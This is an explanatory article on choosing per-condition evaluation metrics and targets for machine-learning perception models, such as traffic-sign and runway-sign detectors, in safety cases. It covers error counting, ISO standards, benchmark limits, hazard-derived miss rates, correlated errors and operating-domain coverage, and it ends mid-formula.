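# Environment-specific evaluation metrics for perception models in safety arguments

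## Perception models, operating conditions and safety cases

A perception model is a machine-learning component that turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into a description of the surroundings that a driver or control system can act on. Cars use perception models to find pedestrians and read traffic signs, and similar models detect runway signs for aircraft and tracks for trains. Because a perception model learns from training examples, developers cannot tell from its code where it will fail and have to find out by testing. A single average score over a test set is a poor guide, because it can be high even if the model fails in fog, at night or on a rare sign, when few of the test images show those conditions or signs.

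Environment-specific evaluation metrics are scores that developers compute separately for each condition in which a system has to work. Developers choose these metrics for a particular application, so that the results can support an argument that the system is safe enough for that use.

### From camera image to speed limit

Traffic-sign recognition is a sequence of steps, each of which can fail in its own ways. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), which presents the main German benchmark for the task, lists these steps as detection, classification and tracking. The camera supplies their input, and the driver or the vehicle uses the result.

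The quality of the camera image limits every later processing step. A distant sign covers few pixels, a near one blurs because it moves quickly across the image, and bad exposure can wash out colours. Fog, darkness and a dirty lens degrade the image further.

The detector then searches the image for signs and draws a box around each one. It may overlook a sign or mistake an advertisement for one. It may also place the box badly, which can cause a classification error. Stallkamp and colleagues traced two classification errors to inaccurate annotation boxes that left the sign off-centre.

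The classifier assigns the content of the box one type from a fixed list. It typically errs by confusing similar signs. In the German benchmark, most methods mistook speed limits mainly for other speed limits, which have the same round shape but a different number. If the sign's type is missing from the list, the classifier cannot answer correctly. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call such inputs "novelty" threats. They also warn that a neural network can give a wrong output with high confidence, so the confidence score is not a reliable way to detect errors.

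A car's camera records each sign in many frames, and the tracking step merges the results into one answer. Stallkamp and colleagues, filming at 25 frames per second, obtained roughly 5 to 250 images per physical sign, depending on the car's speed. If errors in different frames were independent, a recogniser that misses a sign in 20% of single frames would miss it in all of ten frames only about once in ten million signs. But glare, dirt or graffiti tends to affect many frames of the same sign together. In the benchmark, a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the best system's errors. The system failed on half of the images of that sign, which were so over-exposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared. Developers therefore have to measure the error per sign directly, because they cannot calculate it from the error per frame.

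The effect of a misread speed limit depends on who or what uses it. A driver can ignore a wrong number on the dashboard, but a speed controller that uses it as a target may accelerate to that speed. Even a correct reading can mislead if the limit applies only to an exit lane, or if the car has just crossed from Ireland into Northern Ireland, where limits are in miles per hour instead of kilometres per hour.

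Because the steps follow one another, their losses accumulate. Stallkamp and colleagues cite a 2010 system by Ruta and others that correctly detected and classified 85.3% of signs, although its classification error stayed below 9%. If both figures refer to the same signs, the detection and classification rates should multiply to give the overall rate, so detection alone lost at least 6% of signs. A classifier's accuracy is thus at best an upper limit on the accuracy of the whole chain.

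### Counting errors

The basic metrics all start from comparing the model's output with the truth, which human annotators usually supply. A true positive is a sign that is present and that the model reports. A false negative, or miss, is a sign that is present and that the model does not report. A false positive is a report with no matching sign behind it. A true negative is a correct silence, and for a detector it is nearly useless as a count, since an image contains any number of places without a sign. (For this reason engineers often give false positives per image, per hour or per kilometre.) Three ratios follow, with TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives:

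$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

Precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of real signs the model finds, and the miss rate is the share it fails to report. The following table shows all three for an invented test of a speed-limit recogniser on 1,000 signs.

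| Condition | Signs present | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 900 | 882 | 18 | 9 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Night, rain | 100 | 70 | 30 | 14 | 83.3% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 952 | 48 | 23 | 97.6% | 95.2% | 4.8% |

The recogniser misses almost one sign in three on rainy nights, but the total in the bottom row still looks respectable because only a tenth of the test signs come from those nights. If the test set had equal numbers of signs from both conditions, the same model's overall miss rate would be 16%. An overall score therefore depends as much on the mix of the test set as on the model. Engineers call a subset that shares stated conditions, such as "night, rain", a slice.

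An evaluation of sign recognition needs a rule for counting misread signs. If the recogniser reads a 60 speed-limit sign as an 80, a count for each class records a false negative for 60 and a false positive for 80. If the rule only requires the system to detect some speed-limit sign, the same reading counts as a success. The two rules can give very different miss rates for the same output, so a miss rate is hard to interpret unless the counting rule is reported with it.

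Evaluating a detector also requires a rule for when a predicted box matches a real sign. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. This prediction counts as a true positive at a threshold of 0.5, but as both a miss and a false positive at 0.75. The same shift lowers IoU more for smaller signs, and on a sign of 16 by 16 pixels it leaves an IoU of only 0.23. IoU does not measure whether the shift matters for the car, which depends on whether the classifier can still read the crop.

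Detectors also attach a confidence score to each box, and the developer picks the score above which a box counts as a report. Lowering that cut-off finds more signs and usually lets in more false reports. If one plots precision against recall over all possible cut-offs, the area under the curve is the average precision of one class, and the mean over all K classes is the mean average precision (mAP):

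$$AP_k = \int_0^1 p_k(r)\,dr, \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} AP_k$$

Here p_k(r) is the precision for class k at recall r. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds. Ferreira and colleagues put the best mAP on COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, at around 63% in 2024. Because mAP combines precision, recall and sometimes box accuracy over cut-offs that no product would use, this figure does not mean that the best detector missed 37% of objects. Researchers find this combined score convenient for ranking detectors, but a vehicle runs at one cut-off, and two detectors with equal mAP can have quite different miss rates there.

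### The operational design domain and the safety case

The rows in the table above have to come from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions (roads, weather, light, region, speed) in which a system is designed to work. For a speed-limit recogniser, the ODD might cover motorways and rural roads in Germany, by day and by night, dry or in moderate rain, at up to 130 km/h, with no snow on the signs. It defines both where the function may run and what the tests have to represent. If the ODD includes night, a test set without night images leaves part of it untested. Failures on snow-covered signs do not count against the recogniser if the ODD excludes snow, but somebody must then make sure that the function switches off or warns the driver.

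Ferreira and colleagues say that validating a complete ODD is impossible because camera images vary in too many ways at once. A developer can only test a sample of the ODD and argue that the results hold for the rest.

A safety case is the place for that argument. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Its parts are claims (what the developer asserts), evidence (test results, analyses, records) and the argument that connects them. For the speed-limit recogniser, three levels of claims could look like this:

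- Claim 1: Within its ODD, the car's speed-limit function creates no unreasonable risk through a wrong or missing limit.
  - Claim 1.1: In every condition in the ODD, the recogniser misses or misreads no more than a stated share of the signs that the car passes.
    - Claim 1.1.1: At night in rain, the share of missed or misread signs stays below that limit. Evidence: test results on physical signs that do not occur in the training data, with the statistical uncertainty of the measured share.

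Test results directly support only the lowest-level claims, and each higher claim needs further argument. To get from claim 1.1.1 to claim 1.1, the developer has to supply a similar result for each other condition and explain why the list of conditions is complete. A reviewer may accept every test result and still reject claim 1.1, for instance because the ODD permits fog and nobody tested in fog. To get from claim 1.1 to claim 1, the developer has to show that the rest of the vehicle, or the driver, copes with the remaining errors. The "stated share" comes from a vehicle-level hazard analysis and cannot be determined by a perception test.

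### What the ISO standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of road vehicle safety. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It grades safety requirements by four integrity levels, from A to D, with D the most stringent, and its numerical targets concern random hardware faults. A network that runs exactly as built and still misreads a sign in low sun has no fault of this kind. Part 4, on system-level development, expressly excludes the nominal performance of the electronics, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018).

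ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses functional insufficiencies, which are limitations of a system that works as built but can still behave unsafely in some conditions. A triggering condition is the circumstance in the environment that turns such a limitation into unsafe behaviour. Strong light on the right-of-way sign of the German benchmark would be one if a car acted on the misreading. The insufficiency can lie in the implementation or in the specification, so the standard covers an ODD that omits tunnels as well as a weak classifier. It provides a general argument framework, with guidance on design, verification, validation and the operation phase.

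ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance specific to machine learning. It covers the derivation of safety requirements for the AI system, the assurance argument, and a dataset life cycle that includes data requirements and a safety analysis of the data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the safety requirements from sources that include the definition of the input space and the insufficiencies found in operation. The three documents are meant to work together, but not every AI function needs all of them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors, whereas a camera-based sign recogniser would need all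 three.

None of the three documents prescribes a metric or a pass mark for an application such as speed-limit recognition. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest, with sections on designing metrics and thresholds and on the role of quantitative targets, but it leaves the choice to the developer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the hardest step has already been done, which is to break down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and assign them to the AI component. According to the paper, this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves under limited conditions while a human stays ready to take over. A developer can therefore claim conformity with all three documents without specifying which miss rate is acceptable in rain. The 2018, 2022 and 2024 editions are still the published ones, though ISO has marked all three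 for revision.

### The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

With no prescribed metric, it is tempting to borrow one from research. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is the obvious candidate. It contains 51,840 images of German signs in 43 classes, and each image is a crop with one sign in it and a narrow margin around the sign. Stallkamp and colleagues used it for a competition in 2011, in which the best entry, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly. The average of 32 human test persons was 98.84%, and the best individual, who worked through the whole test set, reached 99.22%. (The humans had to judge isolated and often blurred crops, which is not how drivers see signs.)

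The benchmark's organisers put all images of one physical sign into the same subset, so that no network could score by recognising a sign from its training data. Their paper also breaks down the results by type of sign, and these can be well below the overall score. A random forest, an older method that takes a majority vote over many decision trees, reached 96.14% overall but only 87.50% on the signs that end a restriction.

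However, a score of 99.46% is weak evidence about the ODD sketched above. All the images come from about ten hours of daytime video that the team recorded in Germany in March, October and November 2010, so the score does not measure performance at night or with summer foliage in front of signs. The selection also made the task easier. The team labelled signs in 70 classes, then discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine remaining signs, which left 43 classes. At 25 frames per second, 30 images correspond to 1.2 seconds in view. The selection therefore removed rare sign types and signs that a fast car passes in less time, which are among the cases a safety engineer would most like to see.

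The images vary in light and weather, but the annotation files that the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum distributes don't label either, so nobody can calculate a miss rate for rain without adding labels. The files give the image size, the box and the class of each sign, which makes size the only condition they record. Stallkamp and colleagues found that every method had its lowest recognition rate on the smallest images, and that the algorithms' rates also dropped on very close signs.

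The test set is also smaller than its 12,630 images suggest, because each physical sign appears in 30 of them. That leaves 421 signs, fewer than ten per class on average. The score weights all errors equally, so reading a 60 as an 80 counts the same as reading a deer warning as a bend, whatever the consequences on the road.

Most important for the pipeline, every image contains a sign from the list, so the classifier cannot miss a sign, report one that is not there, or encounter an unknown type. The 99.46% is the accuracy of the classification step alone, assuming the earlier steps worked. A companion set, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, restores the detection step with 900 full camera images, each showing zero to six signs. Only 300 of them are used for evaluation, and their annotations again give only the box and the class. A developer who needs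 the miss rate on rainy nights would have to add condition labels by hand and would soon run out of suitable images.

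## Deriving a metric and its target from a hazard

A developer who cannot take an acceptable miss rate from the ISO documents or a research benchmark must derive it from the harm a miss could cause. For example, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts with the probability that aviation guidance tolerates for a missing cockpit warning and calculates from it how often a neural network may overlook a runway sign in a single image.

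### From the hazard to the objective

The sign is the "no entry" sign that pilots meet while taxiing. An aircraft that rolls past it may enter a taxiway in the wrong direction or end up on a road for ground vehicles. The pilot is the main protection against this. The system that Pai analyses, adapted from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and others, adds a forward-facing camera and a network that looks for the sign, so that a distracted crew gets a warning. (The full system can also brake by itself, but the derivation sets that function aside.)

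The safety assessment rates a missing warning as "minor" because the pilot is still watching. In aviation, "minor" means roughly a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew. US guidance accepts minor failures with a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers call the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event a quantitative safety objective, and a system-level safety assessment sets it.

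The objective depends on how the system uses the network's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector and rates its failures as minor if the detector only informs the pilot. If its output feeds the aircraft's autonomous control, the same kind of detector could need development assurance level A or B, the two strictest in aviation.

Engineers next divide the permitted probability among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down to the failures that could cause it. A missing warning can come from the cockpit's warning system, the braking controller, broken hardware or the sign detection. The original assessment sets the permitted probability of missed signs at 4 in 10,000 per flight, then halves it, mainly because an aircraft encounters two "no entry" signs on an average flight. Pai therefore uses an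 objective of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

Neural networks are unusual in fault trees, which normally contain random hardware faults, because a trained network gives the same answer to the same image every time. Pai argues that the randomness comes from the images. If some kinds of image occur more often than others, the network's errors also occur with a certain frequency, which can serve as a failure probability. This probability depends on both the network and its surroundings, so the same network has a different failure probability at a foggier airport.

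### From the objective to a miss rate per image

The network gets twelve images of each sign. Pai takes this number from the earlier study, but it roughly follows from the inputs. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres per second. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres, so the aircraft travels about 66 metres between the warning and stopping. The system has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, enough for twelve images at ten per second.

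The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. Suppose that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses M then follows the binomial distribution:

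$$P(\text{failure to confirm}) = P(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The bracketed term counts the ways in which i misses can fall among twelve images, and the rest is the probability of each way. The result equals the objective of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai then sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves some margin. At that value the formula gives a failure probability of 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the objective. For the test set this means a miss rate of at most 0.1, or a recall of at least 0.9. (The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 also enters the calculation of how many test images the developer needs.)

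A modest recall of 90% suffices because the software needs detections in only half of the images. The permitted miss rate changes a lot with that rule. By the same formula, requiring five detections would permit a miss rate of about 0.17, while requiring seven would permit only about 0.08. A developer could relax the requirement on the network by requiring fewer detections.

This would also produce more false warnings, which the derivation does not count. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing that resembles a "no entry" sign and considers only approaches on which the sign is present. Pai concedes that leaving out false positives and misclassifications makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". The omission would be serious in a speed-limit recogniser, where the network could read a 60 as an 80. The formula would then need at least three outcomes per image, for signs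 that are read correctly, missed or misread. Pai suggests a multinomial model, which allows for this, as future work.

Pai also limits the share of missed images within a single approach to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This second metric is harder to use because, if it applied to every approach, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit on about 11% of them. Three misses out of twelve images are enough to exceed it.

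### Why the average hides the failures

The formula uses one miss rate for all approaches, but real miss rates vary with the weather. The following calculation is not Pai's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose 5% of approaches take place in fog, where the network's per-image miss rate is 0.3, and the rate is 0.0895 on all other approaches. The average is still 0.1, so the network meets the requirement.

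| Condition | Share of approaches | Miss rate per image | Failure to confirm, per approach in this condition | Contribution to all approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5% | 0.30 | 386 in 10,000 | 19.3 in 10,000 |
| No fog | 95% | 0.0895 | 0.24 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| Together | 100% | 0.10 | | 19.5 in 10,000 |
| For comparison: same miss rate everywhere | 100% | 0.10 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |

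The system now fails to confirm about 2 signs in 1,000, ten times the objective, and almost 99% of these failures happen in fog. A failure requires seven misses to coincide, so for small miss rates the failure probability grows roughly with the seventh power of the miss rate. In the example, fog raises the miss rate by a factor of 3.4 and the failure probability by a factor of about 1,600, so the slightly better performance in clear weather cannot make up for the failures in fog.

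These figures support setting a target for each condition. The simplest rule is to require a miss rate below 0.124 in every condition of the ODD, so that each condition meets the objective on its own. A developer could instead allow higher miss rates in rare conditions, as long as the failure rate across all approaches meets the objective. With the clear-weather figure from the table, fog could then have a miss rate of just under 0.2, but only if it occurs on no more than 5% of approaches. At an airport with fog on 20% of approaches, the same network would fail on about 7 in 10,000, more than three times the objective. The stricter rule does not depend on the local weather, which makes it easier to defend for a system that many airports will use.

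Pai does not set separate targets, although the paper offers some support for them. It calls for a careful description of how often different inputs occur and warns that the miss rate may change if those frequencies shift over time.

### Twelve images of the same sign

Even in constant weather, the twelve images do not give the network twelve independent chances to detect the runway sign, because glare and dirt affect many images of a sign together, as they do with traffic signs. The network may well miss the sign in all twelve.

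Suppose this happens on one approach in 1,000 (also an invented figure). The average miss rate rises by at most 0.001, an increase that hardly any test would detect. Yet the system fails on at least 1 approach in 1,000, five times the objective. In the extreme case, where the network sees a sign in either all twelve images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 means it misses one sign in ten.

Some departures from the formula are harmless. A distant sign is smaller in the image, so the network will probably miss it more often in the early images than in the late ones. If the miss rate is 0.2 in the first six images and zero in the last six, the average is 0.1, but seven misses can no longer occur. The danger comes from differences between approaches, because everything that makes one image difficult also affects the next image.

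The formula also shows how heavily the result depends on the independence assumption. If the objective were a hundred times stricter, at 2 in a million, the permitted miss rate would only fall from 0.124 to about 0.06. Halving the miss rate in single images probably would not make the system a hundred times safer. For that, the network would also have to halve its misses on dirty and badly lit signs, which may be the last to improve.

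*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that images from a car are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and only weakly correlated after ten metres. By that rule of thumb, the 19 metres in the runway example contain about two or three independent views instead of twelve. Even that may be too many if the sign is dirty, because the dirt is there in every image.

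The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the overall detection rate. In experiments where a self-driving car followed another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75%. The duration of the gaps had a much stronger effect. A developer who reports only a miss rate per image leaves out how long the gaps last, although the test recordings contain this information.

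Many standard tracking methods make the same assumption of independence between time steps, which researchers have begun to replace. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models detector failures that persist over time. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) keeps a probabilistic guarantee for mobile robots but makes it more cautious, because a danger the robot misses now is likely to be hard to detect a moment later.

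A second network does not solve the problem either. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on small academic datasets and measured how often they failed together. Even the most diverse pairs, with separate training data and different architectures, had an error correlation close to 0.6, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. If two networks each miss 1% of signs, a correlation of 0.6 means that both miss the same sign in about 60 cases in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. The experiments used letters, digits and small photographs, so the correlation may be different for runway or traffic signs, but a developer would have to measure it before claiming any benefit from redundancy.

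### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false, because successive images form a correlated time series. The paper defends the method in two ways.

The first defence is that random behaviour lies between the best case, where the network finds every sign, and the worst, where it systematically misses one in image after image. Requirements derived from the random case meet the objective by construction, so a network that satisfies them will meet it too. The second defence is that the developer may use the assumption only to write the requirements, not to verify them. For verification, Pai demands realistic, correlated image sequences and a check against all ten requirements in the paper, including the one that limits failures per taxi operation.

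The "by construction" claim in the first argument holds only if the network's errors are independent. If we know only that the average miss rate is 0.1, the share of approaches with seven or more misses can be anything from zero to about 17%, depending on how the misses cluster. A network can therefore meet the per-image requirement and still violate the objective, as in the fog example above.

The second argument is sound, but it requires the developer to count failures per approach directly in the test campaign. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a single failure, according to the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues use for rare events. The per-image miss rate cannot replace this test, but it takes much less testing to measure and remains useful as a design target. A network that misses far more than 12% of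 images in some condition should go back to its developers before anyone runs thousands of approaches.

### From crash rates to frames

Carmakers have no direct counterpart to aviation's scale of objectives, so they tend to start from accident statistics. They cannot test a perception system directly against these statistics. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct evidence of better-than-human safety would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about a third of Germany's annual economic output, even under the most favourable assumptions. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to break the accident rate down into smaller quantities that a developer can measure.

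Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, do this with a template for a safety case. The top claim limits the probability of a crash due to a perception error. The template first splits this limit by hazard, for example "the car does not brake for a stopped car ahead". For each hazard it then multiplies three factors:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation, errors}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{situation})$$

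The first factor is how often a dangerous perception failure ends in a crash, the second is how often perception fails dangerously in the situation, and the third is how often the car gets into the situation. Salay and colleagues split the second factor further by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded streets, before deriving a miss rate per frame. The template therefore includes targets for each condition, which Pai's derivation lacks.

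Their case study uses a detector for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, in a car that drives at up to 40 km/h. The tracking software stops tracking another car only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. In the worst case, another five frames without braking make a collision unavoidable. Salay and colleagues therefore count 14 misses during the approach, which lasts up to 55 frames, as dangerous. They use the same binomial formula as Pai, and distinguish ordinary scenes from crowded ones with more than ten objects nearby.

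Crowded scenes make up only about 4% of the data but contribute 89% of the calculated probability of dangerous errors. Yet the detector missed the car ahead slightly less often in crowded frames (4.5%) than in ordinary ones (5.2%). Because there were only 67 crowded frames, against 1,479 ordinary ones, the statistical margin raised the crowded miss rate to 11%, and the binomial formula magnified the difference. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same measured miss rate, the overall probability would have been about a ninth as high. The developer therefore needs more crowded test data first, and may not need to change the detector.

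The result is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The detector processes ten frames per second, so this is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 125 hours of driving. The true rate should be lower, since Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every series of 14 misses. A target always needs its unit, because a tiny probability per frame can amount to a much larger rate per hour.

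They also acknowledge that errors in successive frames may not be independent, and their template allows a different formula for each condition. In rain, they argue, the errors may be independent, but a car with an unusual reflective surface remains difficult in every frame. They expect a detector that misses such a car once to miss it in all later frames too, and they call the binomial formula invalid there. The case study still uses the binomial formula throughout, so its result holds at best for typical cars.

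*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) applies the same template and stopped-car hazard to a camera-based detector, and uses an algorithm to choose the conditions. The algorithm groups images by properties such as weather, type of street, time of day and contrast. The developer then calculates each group's error rate, adds a margin for small samples, and permits operation only where the resulting hazard is acceptable.

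### How far harmless traffic relaxes the target

Most perception errors cause no accident because nothing dangerous is happening at the time. If a car fails to detect the vehicle ahead while that vehicle is pulling away, the error has no consequence. Two related models quantify this masking effect.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision. It multiplies the rate of relevant perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision, and takes the inverse. An error is relevant only if it changes the car's decision, for instance if the car fails to brake when it should.

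The share of dangerous time was estimated from drone recordings of German motorways. A car counted as in danger if the vehicle ahead was braking or if a collision could follow within five seconds. Cars were in danger about 20% of the time. Misses during the rest of the time are treated as harmless, so the target can be five times less strict. If the target is one severe collision in a million hours, about an eighth of the rate for human drivers on German motorways, the perception system may make one relevant miss in 200,000 hours.

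An academic lidar detector was far from this. In 1.4 hours of recordings, Oboril and colleagues found three relevant misses that lasted 17 frames in total. They counted every frame as a separate error, which gives about 12 errors per hour and one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would give one severe collision about every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that one long miss and many short ones can have the same error rate, although they are very different on the road. The worst-case assumptions about speed make both collision figures pessimistic, and a production car would combine several sensors.

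*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses the same motorway recordings and a similar definition of danger. In its model, a car moves at random between normal driving, a correctly perceived hazard, an overlooked hazard and an accident. A new hazard begins after about 18 seconds of normal driving on average. The probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, more than a year of non-stop driving, is almost 2% if the car overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 and 8% if it overlooks 5 in 10,000.

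These results permit far more errors than those of Oboril and colleagues. A car that meets about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours can overlook 1 in 10,000 of them, or about 150, and still have a 98% chance of no accident. The results differ mainly because Oboril and colleagues count a situation as dangerous only if a perception error in it will cause a collision, while Popov and colleagues assume that an overlooked hazard leads to an accident with a probability on the order of 1 in 10,000. Popov and colleagues chose this value for a sensitivity analysis and did not estimate it from data. It accounts for almost all of the additional errors permitted, so a developer needs evidence for it before using it in a safety case.

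The model also cannot show whether long misses are worse than short ones, because it fixes the probability of an accident per overlooked hazard regardless of its duration. Popov and colleagues varied the average duration of an overlooked hazard between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds and found no visible effect on safety. This result follows from the fixed probability, so it does not contradict the experiments in which long gaps in detection caused more collisions.

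Perception is only one part of the risk in this model. If the car's planning still leads to an accident in one in a million correctly perceived hazards, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours rises to about 80%, because correctly perceived hazards are far more common than overlooked ones. A target for the miss rate is therefore of little use if the rest of the vehicle already uses up all the acceptable risk.

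Both models hold only if perception errors are no more frequent in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. Oboril and colleagues treat the two as independent, while Popov and colleagues warn that a hazardous environment may be especially hard to perceive. Heavy rain, for example, both hides a speed-limit sign and lengthens the braking distance of a car that is driving too fast. Suppose that 20% of driving time is dangerous and that errors are three times as frequent then as in the rest. In that case, 43% of all errors fall into dangerous situations, and a developer can relax the target by a factor of only 2.3, instead of five, to account for harmless traffic. The developer should therefore multiply the error rate by the share of dangerous time separately for each condition, then add up the results. Oboril and colleagues' extended formula already does this for speed ranges and types of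 road, and it would work the same way for rain and fog.

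## Describing the operating conditions and sizing the test set

A target for each condition is useful only if the developer knows which conditions the ODD contains and has enough test data for each. The developer breaks the ODD into dimensions, such as weather or light, and each dimension into values, such as rain or night. The breakdown is detailed enough when an annotator can say which values apply to each test image.

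### Dimensions and values

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) offers a standard scheme for describing operating conditions. It sorts them into three groups: scenery elements, which stay in one place, such as roads, junctions and signs; environmental conditions, which include weather and illumination; and dynamic elements, which move and include the vehicle itself. Each group branches into attributes and subattributes. The standard mainly addresses vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, but the scheme also works for a speed-limit recogniser.

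The following table applies it to the German speed-limit ODD from the first section. That ODD did not mention fog, so the developer would have to decide whether to permit it. This version permits it. The boundary for light rain comes from an example in the standard, and the other boundaries are illustrative.

| Dimension | Values | Number | Group in ISO 34503 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | dry; light rain (below 2.5 mm/h); moderate rain (2.5 to 7 mm/h); fog (visibility above 150 m) | 4 | environmental conditions |
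| Light | day; twilight; night | 3 | environmental conditions |
| Sign condition | clean; dirty; partly hidden | 3 | scenery, but left to the developer |
| Distance to the sign | far (over 60 m); medium (30 to 60 m); near (under 30 m) | 3 | added for the camera |
| Road type | motorway; rural road | 2 | scenery |
| Country | Germany | 1 | scenery |

The boundaries matter because, under the standard, an attribute listed without restrictions includes everything below it, so an ODD that just lists "rain" includes a cloudburst. Developers can also make one condition depend on another. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

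For signs, ISO 34503 lists the type, whether the sign is fixed or movable, whether its message can change, whether it is permanent, and possibly its language. It leaves sign quality to whoever defines the ODD. A developer who only copied the list would have no entry for dirty signs, although dirt is an obvious cause of missed detections.

A developer can also start from the ways a camera image can go wrong. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) derives test scenarios from three of them: something hides part of the object, the image loses contrast and fine detail, or it is over-exposed. Checking the table above against these three shows that it has no value for low sun, a likely cause of over-exposed signs like the one in the German benchmark.

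Distance, rainfall and brightness are continuous, but the table divides them into bins. If a recogniser fails only beyond 80 metres, the "far" bin would mix these failures with successes at 65 metres. Narrower bins reduce this mixing but increase the number of combinations. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore avoids bins and models the probability of meeting the safety requirements at every point of the parameter space. That method works with simulated scenarios, in which the tester can set each parameter. Developers who use recorded images are limited to the distances and weather in the recordings, so bins remain the practical choice for them.

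### Pairwise coverage

ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD definition but does not give a formula. The usual measure is coverage, the share of the conditions or combinations of conditions in the ODD that the test data contain. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews such measures and adopts two requirements from earlier work by Alexander and others, that a coverage metric should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven does not meet the first requirement because it has no upper limit.

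The simplest metric that meets both criteria checks each value separately. Four images could show all 13 values in the first four rows of the table. But the night images could then all be dry, leaving the recogniser untested in rain at night. Checking every combination avoids this but quickly becomes impractical. The first four rows alone allow 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, and the two road types double that to 216.

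Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose a compromise called k-projection coverage. The developer picks a small number k, usually 2 or 3, and requires the test data to contain every combination of values for any k dimensions. With k = 2, the data must contain every pair, such as "night, rain" or "rain, dirty sign". In slightly simplified notation, the metric is

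$$\text{cov}_k=\frac{\sum_{|S|=k}\;\sum_{v\in P_S}\min\big(N(v),\,w(v)\big)}{\sum_{|S|=k}\;\sum_{v\in P_S}w(v)}$$

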